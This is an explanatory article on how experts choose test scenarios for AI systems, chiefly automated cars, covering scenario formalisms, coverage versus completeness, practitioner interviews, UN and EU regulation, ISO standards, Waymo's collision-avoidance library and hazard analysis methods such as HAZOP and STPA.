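# Expert judgment in choosing test scenarios for AI systems

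## What a test scenario is and where experts decide

In AI testing, expert judgment means using people's knowledge to decide which situations a system has to face before anyone relies on it. A system that has learned its behaviour from data contains no readable rule for each case, so engineers have to put it into a situation and watch what it does. There are far more situations than anyone can try. Automated driving has the most developed methods for choosing among them, called scenario-based testing, and most of the evidence comes from that field. Developers of language models and AI agents also have to choose which situations to test.

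### Why a few tests say little about the rest

Road traffic can produce an unlimited number of different situations, as Riedmaier, Ponn and colleagues observe in *Survey on Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (2020). Testers therefore run a limited number of chosen situations, mostly in simulation, and reason from those to the others. They don't simply drive instead because nobody can pay for enough miles, and a large change to the software would put the earlier miles in doubt. The survey cites an estimate that a company in the United States would need to drive 11 billion miles to state with enough confidence that its cars have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers by a set margin, and an estimate of 6.6 billion kilometres for a motorway system in Germany.

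That reasoning is shaky for learned systems, which can succeed in one situation and fail in a very similar one. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares driving models on 100 pairs of short simulated routes. The routes in each pair share a location and traffic but differ in one targeted change, such as an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. One of them, SimLingo, went from 79.3% to 55.0%. A conventional rule-based program with full access to the simulator's data fell only from 97.0% to 95.3%, so the changed routes were drivable. These are research models in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues chose changes they expected to be hard, so the size of the drop can't be used to predict how commercial robotaxis would perform.

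Two systems can also look alike or different depending on which variants the tester picks. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, tested driving agents on twelve progressively narrower gaps between two parked cars. On the eight gaps wide enough for a car, the agents TFv6 and BridgeDrive earned nearly the same average driving score, 76.9 and 76.0. On the four that were too narrow, TFv6 stopped every time, while BridgeDrive hit the parked cars every time.

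### From a sentence to a test case

A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings, the road users and the relationships between them. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time. Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2025) trace the adoption of this definition in the safety standard ISO 21448 in *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving*. In the experience of Riedmaier and colleagues, driving scenarios typically last around ten seconds.

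The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can perform the entire driving task on a sustained basis within a specific operational design domain (ODD). The ODD is the set of conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A scenario matters for testing if the system could encounter it while inside or leaving its ODD.

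Engineers write the same scenario at three levels of detail, which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer introduced in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (2018). A functional scenario is a description in words, for people to discuss. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. A concrete scenario fixes a single value for every parameter, so that a simulator or a test track can run it. (Some authors add a formal "abstract" level between the first two.)

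A motorway cut-in, for example, can be described in words as a slower car moving in ahead of the automated car from the neighbouring lane. The table shows what the other two levels might look like, with numbers invented for illustration.

| Parameter | Logical scenario | Concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Own speed | 80 to 130 km/h | 110 km/h |
| Gap to the other car as it moves in | 5 to 60 m | 20 m |
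| How much slower the other car is | 0 to 40 km/h | 30 km/h |
| Light | day, dusk, night | dusk |
| Road surface | dry, wet, icy | wet |

In the concrete version, the automated car closes a 20-metre gap at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. If neither car changed its speed, they would collide after 2.4 seconds. Engineers call this the time to collision, and it is one of the most common measures of how dangerous a moment is.

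A concrete scenario becomes a test case once somebody adds a criterion for passing or failing, and the test cases that a system runs through make up its test suite. The criterion can matter as much as the scenario. In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp (2024) ran four models of a careful driver through 3,620 simulated cut-ins. One model, derived from a clause of the United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, collided 349 times. Another, the regulation's "careful and competent" human driver, collided 538 times. They also counted a fail whenever avoiding a crash would have required braking close to the car's limit. On that criterion, the first model failed 2,481 times and the second 677 times, so the second did better.

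### Coverage and completeness

Suppose a team splits each of the three numerical ranges in the table into ten steps. With three kinds of light and three road surfaces, that makes 10 × 10 × 10 × 3 × 3 = 9,000 concrete scenarios. A fast simulator can run them all, and the team can then truthfully report 100% coverage.

Coverage is the share of a defined set of situations that a test suite includes. The set is complete if it contains every situation that matters. The 9,000 cut-ins do not include a car that moves in and then brakes hard because the traffic ahead has stopped. If the automated car handles that badly, testing only the listed cut-ins will not reveal it, and coverage will stay at 100%. A similar omission appears in one version of the cut-in that De Gelder and Op den Camp modelled on the UN regulation, in which the other car keeps a constant speed along the road. When they let it speed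 up or slow down, the simulated results generally came closer to those from the recorded traffic.

Published work does not always distinguish coverage from completeness. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging test suites in simulated driving, computes coverage as the share of predefined bins that the tests have filled, which is coverage in the strict sense. *SCOUT* (2025), a framework for assessing driving data, uses coverage to mean how fully a dataset includes all possible conditions, behaviours and hazards of the ODD, which is closer to completeness. Nobody can compute this directly, because nobody has a full list of those conditions, behaviours and hazards. Practitioners in the multi-company study *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) described no established method for telling when they had covered enough.

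### The decisions inside the process

Completeness depends on choices people make before and during testing. *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into steps: finding scenarios, setting safety requirements, deriving test cases, running them, evaluating the results and building a safety argument from them. It lists sixteen conditions that need supporting evidence before such tests can help justify a car's approval. Most of these conditions also require a person to make a decision.

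Experts first decide which phenomena matter. For example, spray from a lorry can hide a car that is about to cut in, but spray becomes a test parameter only after someone has thought of it. Experts make this decision using their own experience and written sources such as traffic law, system specifications and older scenario catalogues.

Somebody then decides which classes of scenario to keep. As Neurohr and colleagues note, sorting all traffic into classes does not reduce the work unless some classes are left out, and each omission needs a sound argument. A team might drop oncoming traffic from a motorway system's tests because a barrier separates the two directions, but it would then have to address wrong-way drivers. Teams also leave out easy cases. Riedmaier and colleagues consider it safe to disregard cut-ins where the other car is far ahead and moving faster, since the tester learns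 nothing from them. That is sensible for a human driver, but calling a case easy is also a judgment about the system being tested. In the *Fail2Drive* tests, when lorries or hay bales completely blocked the road, the car only had to stop. The learned planner PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score there, even though the simulator gave it the exact position of every object.

Within each class, people choose parameters and their ranges. De Gelder and Op den Camp say the UN regulation doesn't explain its parameters for cut-ins, and they tested other choices. When they removed the other car's sideways speed, so that it entered the lane instantly, the driver models had less time to react, and many simulations produced dangerous moments that the recorded version of the same event did not. More parameters are not always better, because each one multiplies the number of combinations and makes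 it harder to estimate how often each occurs.

Setting requirements means turning a phrase such as "keep a safe distance" into metres. Deriving test cases means choosing a finite number of values from continuous ranges, so a gap of 22 metres may go untested because it falls between two chosen values. A team can favour values that are common on real roads, assuming that frequent situations are the relevant ones, but it then risks discarding the rare combination that causes a crash. If it favours dangerous values instead, it needs a criticality measure, which is a number that expresses how close a situation comes to an accident, and a threshold for counting a situation as critical.

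Choosing the measure and choosing the threshold are both judgments. The example cut-in, with 2.4 seconds to collision, is critical if the threshold is three seconds but not if it is two. The measure also ignores the road surface, so it treats 2.4 seconds on dry asphalt the same as 2.4 seconds on ice. Neurohr and colleagues doubt that any single measure can capture all kinds of danger. They discuss a proposal to fit the threshold to scenarios that people have labelled by hand, though the threshold would still depend on those people's opinions.

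After that, engineers still have to show that the simulator reproduces whatever makes the situation dangerous, such as wet tyres. Someone has to decide how to interpret 8,999 passes out of 9,000, because a success rate may be an adequate measure for a comfort function but the wrong one for a safety goal. The scenario set also needs revising as new vehicles, rules and habits appear on the road.

### Two weaknesses of expert selection

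Neurohr and colleagues make two arguments against leaving the choice of scenarios to experts alone. First, the phenomena that experts identify may not match the relevant ones. Systematic methods can limit this mismatch, and writing the phenomena down lets reviewers see it, but neither guarantees a complete list. Second, people cannot work through all the combinations. An expert may know that dusk, spray and a short gap each make a cut-in harder and still never consider the three together with a particular speed.

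A computer can enumerate millions of combinations of known factors, so experts' limited ability to work through combinations is a good reason to support them with automation, as Neurohr and colleagues recommend. But enumeration cannot find a factor that nobody included. The gap between identified and relevant phenomena is therefore the more serious of the two problems, although the 2020 paper argues for it from principle and does not measure its size.

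Automation also depends on the assumption that small changes in the parameters produce small changes in behaviour. If so, a pass at 20 metres and another at 24 metres are evidence about the result at 22. Neurohr and colleagues warn that this cannot be taken for granted when a learned system handles perception, since slight changes in an image can alter what the system recognises. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (Schütt, Ransiek and colleagues, 2023) summarises an experiment by Mori and colleagues that supports this warning. The researchers tested a neural perception system on a grid of parameter values and estimated its behaviour between the grid points. A finer grid reduced the errors at first, but below a certain step size it no longer helped.

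### Judgment inside recorded data

Neurohr and colleagues find that judgment is also needed when scenarios come from recorded traffic, even though no one has to imagine them. The approach assumes that the recordings contain some trace of everything that matters, and people decide what to record: which objects and relations to observe, with which sensors, and at which places. They then have to argue that those places represent the ODD.

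The study by de Gelder and Op den Camp shows how much choice this can involve. They used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on six stretches of German motorway. The data contained 2,992 cut-ins, of which they kept the 362 where the other car was clearly slower and less than two seconds ahead. The recorded traffic included no collisions or near-collisions, so the researchers introduced most of the danger themselves by changing the starting distance. They ran each cut-in at ten distances, from 2 seconds down to 0.2, which gave the 3,620 simulations.

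When an algorithm forms the categories, experts still make judgments in setting up the analysis. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort scenarios from the same motorway recordings. They described each scenario by the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles over three seconds. They did not include light or road surface, so the network could not form a category for wet roads at dusk. They then calculated how many scenarios a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every category above a given frequency. For categories that make up at least one in a thousand scenarios, they needed 3,853 scenarios with 64 categories and 35,773 with 253. For categories that make up at least one in a hundred thousand, they needed close to 300,000 with either number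 of categories. The analyst chooses the number of categories and how rare a category can be and still count, and the researchers report that they have no reliable measure for finding the right number of categories.

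## How test teams and regulators choose driving scenarios

Car companies rarely publish how they choose test scenarios, so researchers have asked the people who do it. For *Industry Practices for Challenging Autonomous Driving Systems with Critical Scenarios* (2023), Song, Engström and Runeson interviewed 13 practitioners from seven companies in Sweden during 2022. They found that people still chose most scenarios, both routine and dangerous, by hand. At one large manufacturer, teams of test engineers analysed the system, planned the testing and picked the scenarios. Another manufacturer had started to involve developers, who know the design better than the testers do. All the interviewees were interested in using search algorithms to find dangerous scenarios, but very few did so.

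### Where engineers start

One engineer described starting at the boundary of the operational design domain (ODD). The team decides which conditions the car should and should not be expected to meet, then creates scenarios along the line between the two. For a car designed to drive in light rain but not in heavy rain, one scenario might be a shower that gets heavier during the journey. Another interviewee saw the switch from one ODD to another as a grey area that was certain to expose more dangerous scenarios.

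This works only if the ODD is precise. Interviewees complained that ODD descriptions often leave open how to measure rain, fog or snow, or what counts as a dry road, so two engineers could put the boundary in different places. The descriptions also omit some dangers, such as broken components, so a team that works only from the ODD will not test for them.

Engineers also start from what they know the system does badly. One interviewee's team looked for scenarios in which a single camera would misjudge distance. Elsewhere in the same company, experts in a hazard analysis listed a system's known weaknesses and their triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a weakness into hazardous behaviour, such as a low sun shining into a camera.

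To test how far a sensor can detect objects, that company looked for the worst case and assumed the car would be safe in anything milder. The shortcut saves a lot of testing, but it depends on engineers knowing which case is worst for the system. The situations that are hard for a learned system may differ from those that are hard for a person, as the blocked roads in the *Fail2Drive* tests showed.

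The choice of scenarios also changes during development. Two engineers at another manufacturer said they put little effort into dangerous scenarios early on, because a prototype may fail even the simplest ones. Later they concentrate on whichever functions the developers have just added. They move on to abrupt cut-ins, bad weather and pedestrians who step into the road only once the car can handle most common situations. They judge from experience when each stage ends and have no formal rule for it.

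Legal responsibility can also affect which scenarios a team chooses. One interviewee argued that a company that supplies only driving software might concentrate on scenarios it knows are a problem, whereas the manufacturer of the whole vehicle has to make sure the car can handle everything in its operational design domain (ODD). If so, two competent teams could choose different scenarios for the same software.

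### What counts as critical

Practitioners call the scenarios they most want to find "critical", but they disagree about what the word means. Ten of the 13 interviewees used it for scenarios that could lead to harm. Two engineers preferred to look for "edge cases", which show where the system's performance starts to degrade, whether or not anyone is in danger. A sensor specialist called any scenario critical if a function fails in it, such as when a sensor misses an object. Another engineer used the word for scenarios that almost never happen. Several interviewees thought that every relevant scenario was critical, at least while the technology is immature.

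These definitions lead to different test suites. If the earlier cut-in with 2.4 seconds to collision happens often and the sensors detect the other car clearly, an engineer looking for danger would keep it, but engineers looking for rare events or sensor failures would drop it.

One interviewee pointed out that "we don't know if a scenario is critical or not until we test it". This is a serious problem for selecting scenarios by how critical they are, because the selection depends on the test result. Experts can avoid this problem when they understand what makes a situation hard, as they do for braking distances, but they understand much less about learned perception. Two engineers who worked on safety arguments admitted that they didn't really know which scenarios were critical for their perception system.

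Which scenarios are critical also depends on the car. A car that relies on cameras alone has different weaknesses from one that also has radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). One company's list of critical scenarios may therefore be of little use to another, even if their cars have the same functions.

### The limits of experts' lists

The interviewees valued expert knowledge most at the beginning of a project, when it quickly gives a team something to test. One engineer said that it provides a good foundation but "soon hits the ceiling on the coverage". Experts also have limited time. Another interviewee observed that engineers don't know everything about real traffic, and that their experience shapes which risks they notice.

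One engineer thought experts might be enough to choose test scenarios for a car with a small operational design domain (ODD), such as a limited area, since they could recognise most of the critical scenarios there and give the car a safe response to the rest. A testing specialist at another company thought this highly unlikely. The specialist said that wheels coming off other vehicles cause many accidents every year, and that nobody can list every way an object might fall onto a road.

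The specialist is right that the list of scenarios will never be complete, but the engineer's proposal doesn't need it to be. The engineer mentioned a Tesla that could not classify a horse-drawn carriage, and thought it reasonable to leave such a scenario out of the tests if the car slows down or pulls over whenever it meets something it doesn't recognise. Engineers then have to test that safe response instead, and the car still has to notice that something is unfamiliar.

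Nobody in the study wanted to do without experts. One interviewee said that finding critical scenarios takes a lot of expert work even when a company uses recorded data or a search algorithm. Others had found that search algorithms produce unrealistic or extremely unlikely scenarios, which an expert then has to sort out.

All of this evidence comes from what interviewees said. Song and colleagues asked for general views, partly to avoid confidential details, and did not compare any company's list with the situations its cars later met. The interviews therefore give good reasons to expect a limit on coverage, but they can't show how low that limit is.

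### Deciding when there are enough scenarios

Four years later, practitioners still had no way to tell when they had covered enough scenarios. *In the Driver's Seat* interviewed nine people at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. They said they were continually adding scenarios from road data and, increasingly, from generative AI.

Expert judgment also helped the companies decide when to stop testing, alongside several kinds of evidence. One company checked results against requirements it had set before testing began. Another released its system in stages, with a mileage target for each. Two interviewees said they relied partly on engineering experience when the numbers were inconclusive, and two others said time and money affected how much they tested. One company set out its evidence in a structured safety argument, but the interviewee who described it said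 its top-level question, what counts as "safe enough", remained hard to answer.

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, worked with an unnamed car company on a rapid review of research that could help with testing. In a rapid review, researchers look for the papers most useful to practitioners rather than every relevant one. Four of the company's practitioners proposed twelve questions about testing, half of them about completeness and coverage in general.

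Five practitioners then rated the questions for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, with an average of 4.4 out of 5, were about end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model turns sensor data into driving. One was how this design changes testing, and the other was how to argue that the testing is complete. The general questions about coverage scored lower, between 2.8 and 3.4. With only five raters, a one-point change in one person's rating shifts an average by 0.2, so the exact order means little.

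The researchers searched for papers on the top two questions and selected 17 from 1,389. Sixteen proposed ways to generate dangerous scenarios, and the other was about completeness. That paper describes a method that finds recordings of particular driving skills, such as changing lanes, learns how their parameters vary together, and creates plausible variations. Practitioners liked it but still wanted to know how much coverage to aim for and how much they could realistically achieve. The review suggests that researchers have given these practitioners far more help with finding new scenarios than with deciding when to stop. It included only papers explicitly about end-to-end systems, so research on completeness may be less scarce elsewhere.

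Practitioners' reactions to the other sixteen papers show what experts can add to computer-generated scenarios. They doubted that some scenarios could occur in real traffic, especially where an algorithm had altered individual pixels in a camera image. One paper's idea of confusing the driving system with a pattern printed on a pedestrian's T-shirt sounds stranger, but practitioners took it more seriously. They said that clothing colours had already caused perception systems to miss pedestrians partly or entirely.

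The three studies agree, but they aren't independent, because Qunying Song is the first author of all of them. For the Swedish study, the researchers started with people they knew or could easily reach, then asked interviewees to recommend others. Seven of the 13 interviewees came from two manufacturers. For the 2026 interviews, seven of the nine participants came through the researchers' own contacts, and public calls on LinkedIn and X recruited nobody. The rapid review covers one company, and two of its four authors work at Volvo Cars. Samples like these can show that a practice or problem exists but not how common it is, so ten of 13 interviewees can't be taken to represent three-quarters of the industry.

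### Scenarios in regulations and consumer tests

Standards committees also influence what companies test. Two of the Swedish interviewees said they cover scenarios from known standards first and spend less effort on others. If other companies do the same, a situation that a committee overlooks is more likely to go untested at many of them.

Some committees specify the scenarios themselves. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, provided the cut-in model that de Gelder and Op den Camp tested. Its guidance also covers a car ahead that brakes suddenly and one that changes lanes and reveals an obstacle. Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, publishes protocols that set speeds and positions for scenarios such as a child running out from behind parked cars. Because every car faces the same situation, buyers can compare the results. Manufacturers also know the test in advance.

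An accident can put a scenario on such a list. One of the Swedish interviewees gave the example of the "moose test", in which a driver swerves sharply around an obstacle. It became a standard test after cars rolled over while avoiding obstacles that appeared suddenly. At the interviewee's company, accident researchers analyse every accident involving a customer's car, pick out the critical scenarios and publish them in an annual report for testing.

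Fixed lists become harder to maintain as cars take over more of the driving. In *Certification of AVs*, slides published by the UN's telecommunications agency, Balcombe (2020) argued that regulators could not define physical track tests for every combination of automated system and operational design domain (ODD), and would have to update the tests continually if they tried. Balcombe proposed testing most driving behaviour in simulation instead, using scenarios drawn from crash data, risk assessment, developers' experience, systematic variation of parameters and engineering for specific hazards.

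EU Regulation 2022/1426 combines tests with evidence from the manufacturer. It distinguishes nominal scenarios, which are foreseeable and need no emergency action, from critical ones, in which unexpected conditions such as traffic or weather require it. Most of the Swedish interviewees used "critical" more broadly. According to Song and colleagues, the car must cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios in its ODD, including some that nobody has recorded but engineers can derive or extrapolate from a description.

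The European Union explains in the regulation's introductory text that, because automated driving systems are so complex, the manufacturer has to supplement the tests with documents showing that the car poses no unreasonable risk "in the relevant scenarios" throughout its lifetime. The legislators chose the broad classes of scenario and set the standard of proof, but they left the manufacturer's experts to decide much of what is relevant and foreseeable. Those experts have to persuade the approval authority that they decided well.

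### The new UN regulation

In June 2026, the United Nations' forum for vehicle regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules were not yet in force in early December. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries that belong to the underlying 1958 agreement six months to object. The regulation will fail only if more than one-fifth of them object. That seems unlikely, since the countries that took part in the June vote were unanimous, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars*. The secretary of the working party that drafted the rules expected them to take effect in January 2027.

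The drafting took five years. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists governments, the car industry and international standards organisations among the participants. The United States belongs to a separate 1998 agreement, whose members approved identical rules and will each decide how much of them to adopt at home.

These experts based the rules on evidence from manufacturers rather than on a fixed list of tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a manufacturer has to make a safety case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. A safety case is a structured argument in which evidence supports each claim about safety. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026) show that this approach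 was deliberate. The drafting group's Japanese co-chair said that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods with pass or fail criteria.

The manufacturer chooses most of the scenarios and runs them in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads. The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case and can have its own assessor run confirmatory tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises an April 2026 European Commission proposal that explains how assessors should choose scenarios for these tests. The choice would depend on the driving function, its operational design domain (ODD) and the scenarios in the safety case. Assessors could also consider the manufacturer's system description and safety claims, and could test inside the ODD, at its boundary or beyond it.

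An assessor who knows the design can aim tests at its weak points. But much of that knowledge comes from the manufacturer's documents, so an assessor who follows them closely could overlook the same things as the manufacturer. SAE, an engineering standards organisation, addressed part of this problem in a proposal that GlobalAutoRegs also lists. Under the proposal, the authority could name situations missing from the manufacturer's evidence and ask for further tests. The authority could also vary the starting conditions or parameter ranges of scenarios the manufacturer had already run, to check that the original results were representative.

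A second group of experts would then examine the first group's list and should catch some omissions. They will catch more if they think differently from the first group. If assessors and manufacturers have the same training and rely on the same standards and accident reports, they may well overlook the same scenarios.

### ISO 34502 and 34505

The international standard ISO 34502 gives manufacturers a method for building their scenario sets. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes its main ideas. Engineers identify risk factors, derive potentially critical scenarios from them and check that the system is free of unreasonable risk in those scenarios. They can set the safety target as a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, such as less than one event in a given number of hours, or they can require the system to prevent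 any accident that a model of a competent and careful driver would prevent. To avoid testing every combination of parameters, they can divide the combinations into segments and test representatives of each.

ISO 34505 is for teams that already have some scenarios. According to the scope published by the standards body BSI, it applies to any ADS and covers how to evaluate scenarios and turn them into test cases with objectives, steps and expected results. Its criteria for judging test cases include how frequent, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the tests cover the requirements and the conditions of use. These criteria can favour different scenarios. A gentle cut-in is frequent but hardly critical, while a wheel bouncing across the motorway is critical but rare, so a team with time to test only one has to decide whether frequency or criticality matters more.

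### Waymo's collision-avoidance library

Waymo runs a robotaxi service in the United States. Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, describe in unusual detail how the company chose scenarios as of 2022, when its cars drove on city streets in San Francisco and Phoenix but not on motorways. Waymo's scenario library covers situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve urgently. The company used other methods to test for sensor failures and similar faults.

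The engineers began with a simple language for describing conflicts. It has terms for the type of road user, where each starts and ends, traffic signals and signs, road features, and manoeuvres such as a left turn. They combined these terms systematically to produce a large set of candidate scenarios. They removed those outside the ODD and those in which the paths could not cross, such as two cars approaching from opposite directions and both turning right. They then added factors that could make a conflict harder for the system, including hidden objects, steep hills and a low sun.

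Next, Waymo's engineers checked the library against records of human crashes to confirm that it included every known type. Police reports and crash investigations contain little detail about the moments before impact, and some types of collision are under-reported, so the engineers also used dashcam footage and studies that had recorded ordinary people's driving, including near-crashes. Once test cars were on the road, the engineers compared the conflicts the cars encountered to those in the library and added any that were missing. When Waymo moved to a new area, they started from the existing library and looked for how the area differed.

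Waymo staged many of the scenarios on a test track to obtain realistic sensor data, using dummies in place of pedestrians where the risk was too high. It then replayed the recordings in simulation, often after moving the other road users closer or changing their speed. Engineers created some scenarios entirely by computer, such as those that needed high speeds or a tram.

Waymo compared the car with a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, and this comparison also influenced which scenarios went into the library. A scenario doesn't help separate good driving from bad if the model always avoids a collision in it, or never can. The team therefore varied the model's reaction time and checked whether its collision rate changed. In an invented example, a version with fast reactions crashes in 10 of 100 scenarios with cyclists and a slow version crashes in 11. The difference is very small,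 so the team would add more scenarios. If the slow version crashed in 30, the set would already separate the two versions clearly.

The car had to do at least as well as the model in each group of scenarios, counting both collisions and likely serious injuries. Good results with other cars could not make up for poor results with cyclists. Waymo also gave the model faster reactions in scenarios with pedestrians and cyclists, which made the standard harder to meet. The scenarios are not weighted by how often they happen in traffic, so the results can't be converted into an expected crash rate.

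This process is more systematic than what most of the Swedish interviewees described, but it still depends on experts. Experts chose the terms of the language and the factors that make a conflict harder, and a danger that fits neither can enter the library only through crash records or road testing. The process also selects scenarios by how hard they are for a human-like driver, so it gives little attention to easy ones, which a learned system may still fail. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge this and leave such failures to Waymo's other methods, including hazard analysis and large-scale simulation of ordinary driving.

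They also state that the library "converges to a representative set" of such conflicts for a given ODD. The repeated checks against road testing make this plausible for conflicts that happen fairly often. If the library is converging, the test cars should find fewer and fewer new types of conflict as they drive more miles. But a conflict that happens once in many millions of miles could be missing from the library for years without affecting that trend.

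## Hazard analysis as a way to find scenarios

Engineers can use hazard analysis to look for a rare conflict before it happens on the road. They work through a description of the system with a fixed set of questions and write down the ways it could hurt someone. The knowledge still comes from experts, but the questions help them consider parts of the system, and kinds of trouble, that they might otherwise pass over.

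### Four techniques

The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the early 1960s. A team starts from a drawing of the design, such as a diagram of pipes and valves, and a statement of what each section should do. It then pairs a short list of guide words with the quantities that matter in that section. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014) lists "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than" as common guide words. Pairing "more" with "flow" gives "increased flow", and the team has to say what could cause that, what it would lead to and whether the existing safeguards are enough. The team records the deviations in a worksheet, and each one can become a scenario. Software has no flow or pressure, so Teikari also describes a version with longer prompts, for example that a function keeps running after it should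 have stopped.

Fault tree analysis starts with an accident the team already knows about and a description of the design, and works backwards to the causes. Bell Laboratories devised it in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile. At each level, the team asks what could directly cause the event above. They join the causes with OR if any one would be enough and with AND if all must occur together. The output is a set of minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of basic events that would cause the accident. In one of Teikari's examples, two pumps fill a tank, and either can fill it alone. Each pump can fail in four ways, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 cut sets, each with two failures.

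In a fault tree for a collision after a cut-in, one cut set might be a short gap, heavy spray and a camera that can't see through the spray. The tree helps people find such combinations, which they might miss even if they had thought of each condition separately. But it won't include spray if everyone forgot about it, and experiments suggest that people seldom notice how much a tree leaves out.

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts with a system's parts and works towards accidents. Analysts list the components or functions and ask how each could fail, why, and how the failure would affect the whole system. They score each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, combine the scores into a priority number, and record each failure as a row in a table. One row might describe mud on a camera lens, which stops the car detecting the lane markings and causes it to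 drift. A tester could turn that row into a scenario where the car drives round a bend with a muddy lens. The method requires analysts to know how a part can fail, and Teikari notes that they generally know this for hardware, from operating experience, but not for software.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson began developing in 2004, doesn't assume that an accident requires something to fail. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software treated the signals as evidence of a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the ground.

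STPA analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that send commands and receive feedback. For every command they ask four questions:

- Could it be dangerous not to give the command?
- Could it be dangerous to give it?
- Could it come too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- Could it stop too soon or last too long?

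Each answer has to state the context, because the same command can be safe at one moment and dangerous at another. For example, an aircraft's automatic brakes should come on after landing but not during a normal take-off. Finally, the analysts work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as wrong feedback. The output is a list of "loss scenarios", which testers can use to define test cases.

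### The cut-in under two sets of prompts

The prompts affect which scenarios a team finds. For the motorway cut-in, a HAZOP team could apply its guide words to the other car's movement. The entries in this table and the next are illustrations.

| Guide word | Deviation | Scenario to test |
|---|---|---|
| No | The other car never moves in | It signals for a minute but stays in its own lane |
| More | It moves sideways too fast | It swerves in to avoid debris |
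| Less | It moves sideways too slowly | It drifts across the line over ten seconds |
| Part of | It moves in only partly | It drives astride the line for 300 metres |
| Reverse | It moves back out | It pulls in, then returns to its lane as the automated car brakes |
| As well as | Something else moves in too | A second car enters the same gap from the other side |
| Other than | Something other than a car moves in | A loose wheel rolls across the line |

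An STPA team would start from a command the driving system gives, here most obviously "brake". STPA treats the last two rows of this table as one type.

| Unsafe command | Context | Scenario to test |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The other car is moving in at a short distance | Spray hides it from the sensors |
| Given | Nobody is cutting in | A car wobbles within its own lane, and the automated car brakes with a lorry close behind |
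| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The automated car is already swerving | It starts to steer round the other car, then brakes hard on a wet road |
| Stops too soon | Traffic ahead has come to a halt | The other car moves in, pulls away for a moment and then brakes hard |
| Lasts too long | The other car has left the lane again | The automated car keeps slowing down in fast traffic |

The car straddling the line, the two cars entering at once and the loose wheel appear only in the HAZOP table. That table misses the lorry behind and the brake released too soon, which are in the STPA table, because guide words about the other car's movement don't lead people to consider the automated car's own actions or the vehicle following it. STPA also identifies the scenario in which a car moves in and then brakes for stopped traffic, which was missing from the 9,000 cut-ins counted earlier.

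Much of this difference comes from what each team applied its prompts to. A HAZOP team that applied "more" to the automated car's own braking would soon think of the lorry. An STPA team could find the car astride the line in its last step, by asking why the system failed to brake. Neither set of prompts supplies the spray or the wheel. Someone still has to think of a wheel when the prompt "other than" directs the team to consider something else.

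### From a weakness to a test case

An automated car can cause an accident even when all its parts are working. The standard ISO 21448, on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), covers this kind of harm. *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Zhu, 2025), a doctoral thesis from a collaboration with Volkswagen, explains the chain of events using a gantry over a road. The weakness is that the car's software can mistake a gantry for a wall. The gantry is the triggering condition, and the hazardous behaviour is that the car brakes for no reason. If another car is following closely, it may hit the automated car from behind.

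To test for a weakness, engineers identify what in the operational design domain (ODD) could trigger it, put that condition into a scenario and count the hazardous behaviour as a failure. For example, if a lane-keeping camera can't tell a lane marking from a reflection in water, the triggering condition is a wet road. The scenario could be a bend after rain, and the car fails if it leaves its lane.

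This works when engineers already know the weakness. When they don't, they have to propose conditions that might cause trouble and test whether the car handles them safely. Zhu argues that fault trees and FMEA help little here because they record how a condition, a weakness and a behaviour are connected but don't help engineers find the condition. ISO 21448 recommends STPA for finding triggering conditions, but Zhu thinks it gives too little guidance on the crucial step of identifying scenarios. For example, a missing command to slow down could be dangerous in countless scenarios, and experts have to brainstorm a few of them.

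Zhu's own method gives the brainstorming more structure. Experts divide a scenario into manoeuvres and use guide words such as "too late" and "too little" to derive dangerous versions of each. They then draw up a grid of the things in the scene against the system's functions, and ask in each cell whether that thing could disrupt that function and so cause the dangerous manoeuvre. In one scenario, the car should have passed a cyclist at a steady speed, and the dangerous version was a sudden stop. The analysis suggested that if the cyclist was touching a bike rack, the system might detect the two as a single vehicle crossing the lane.

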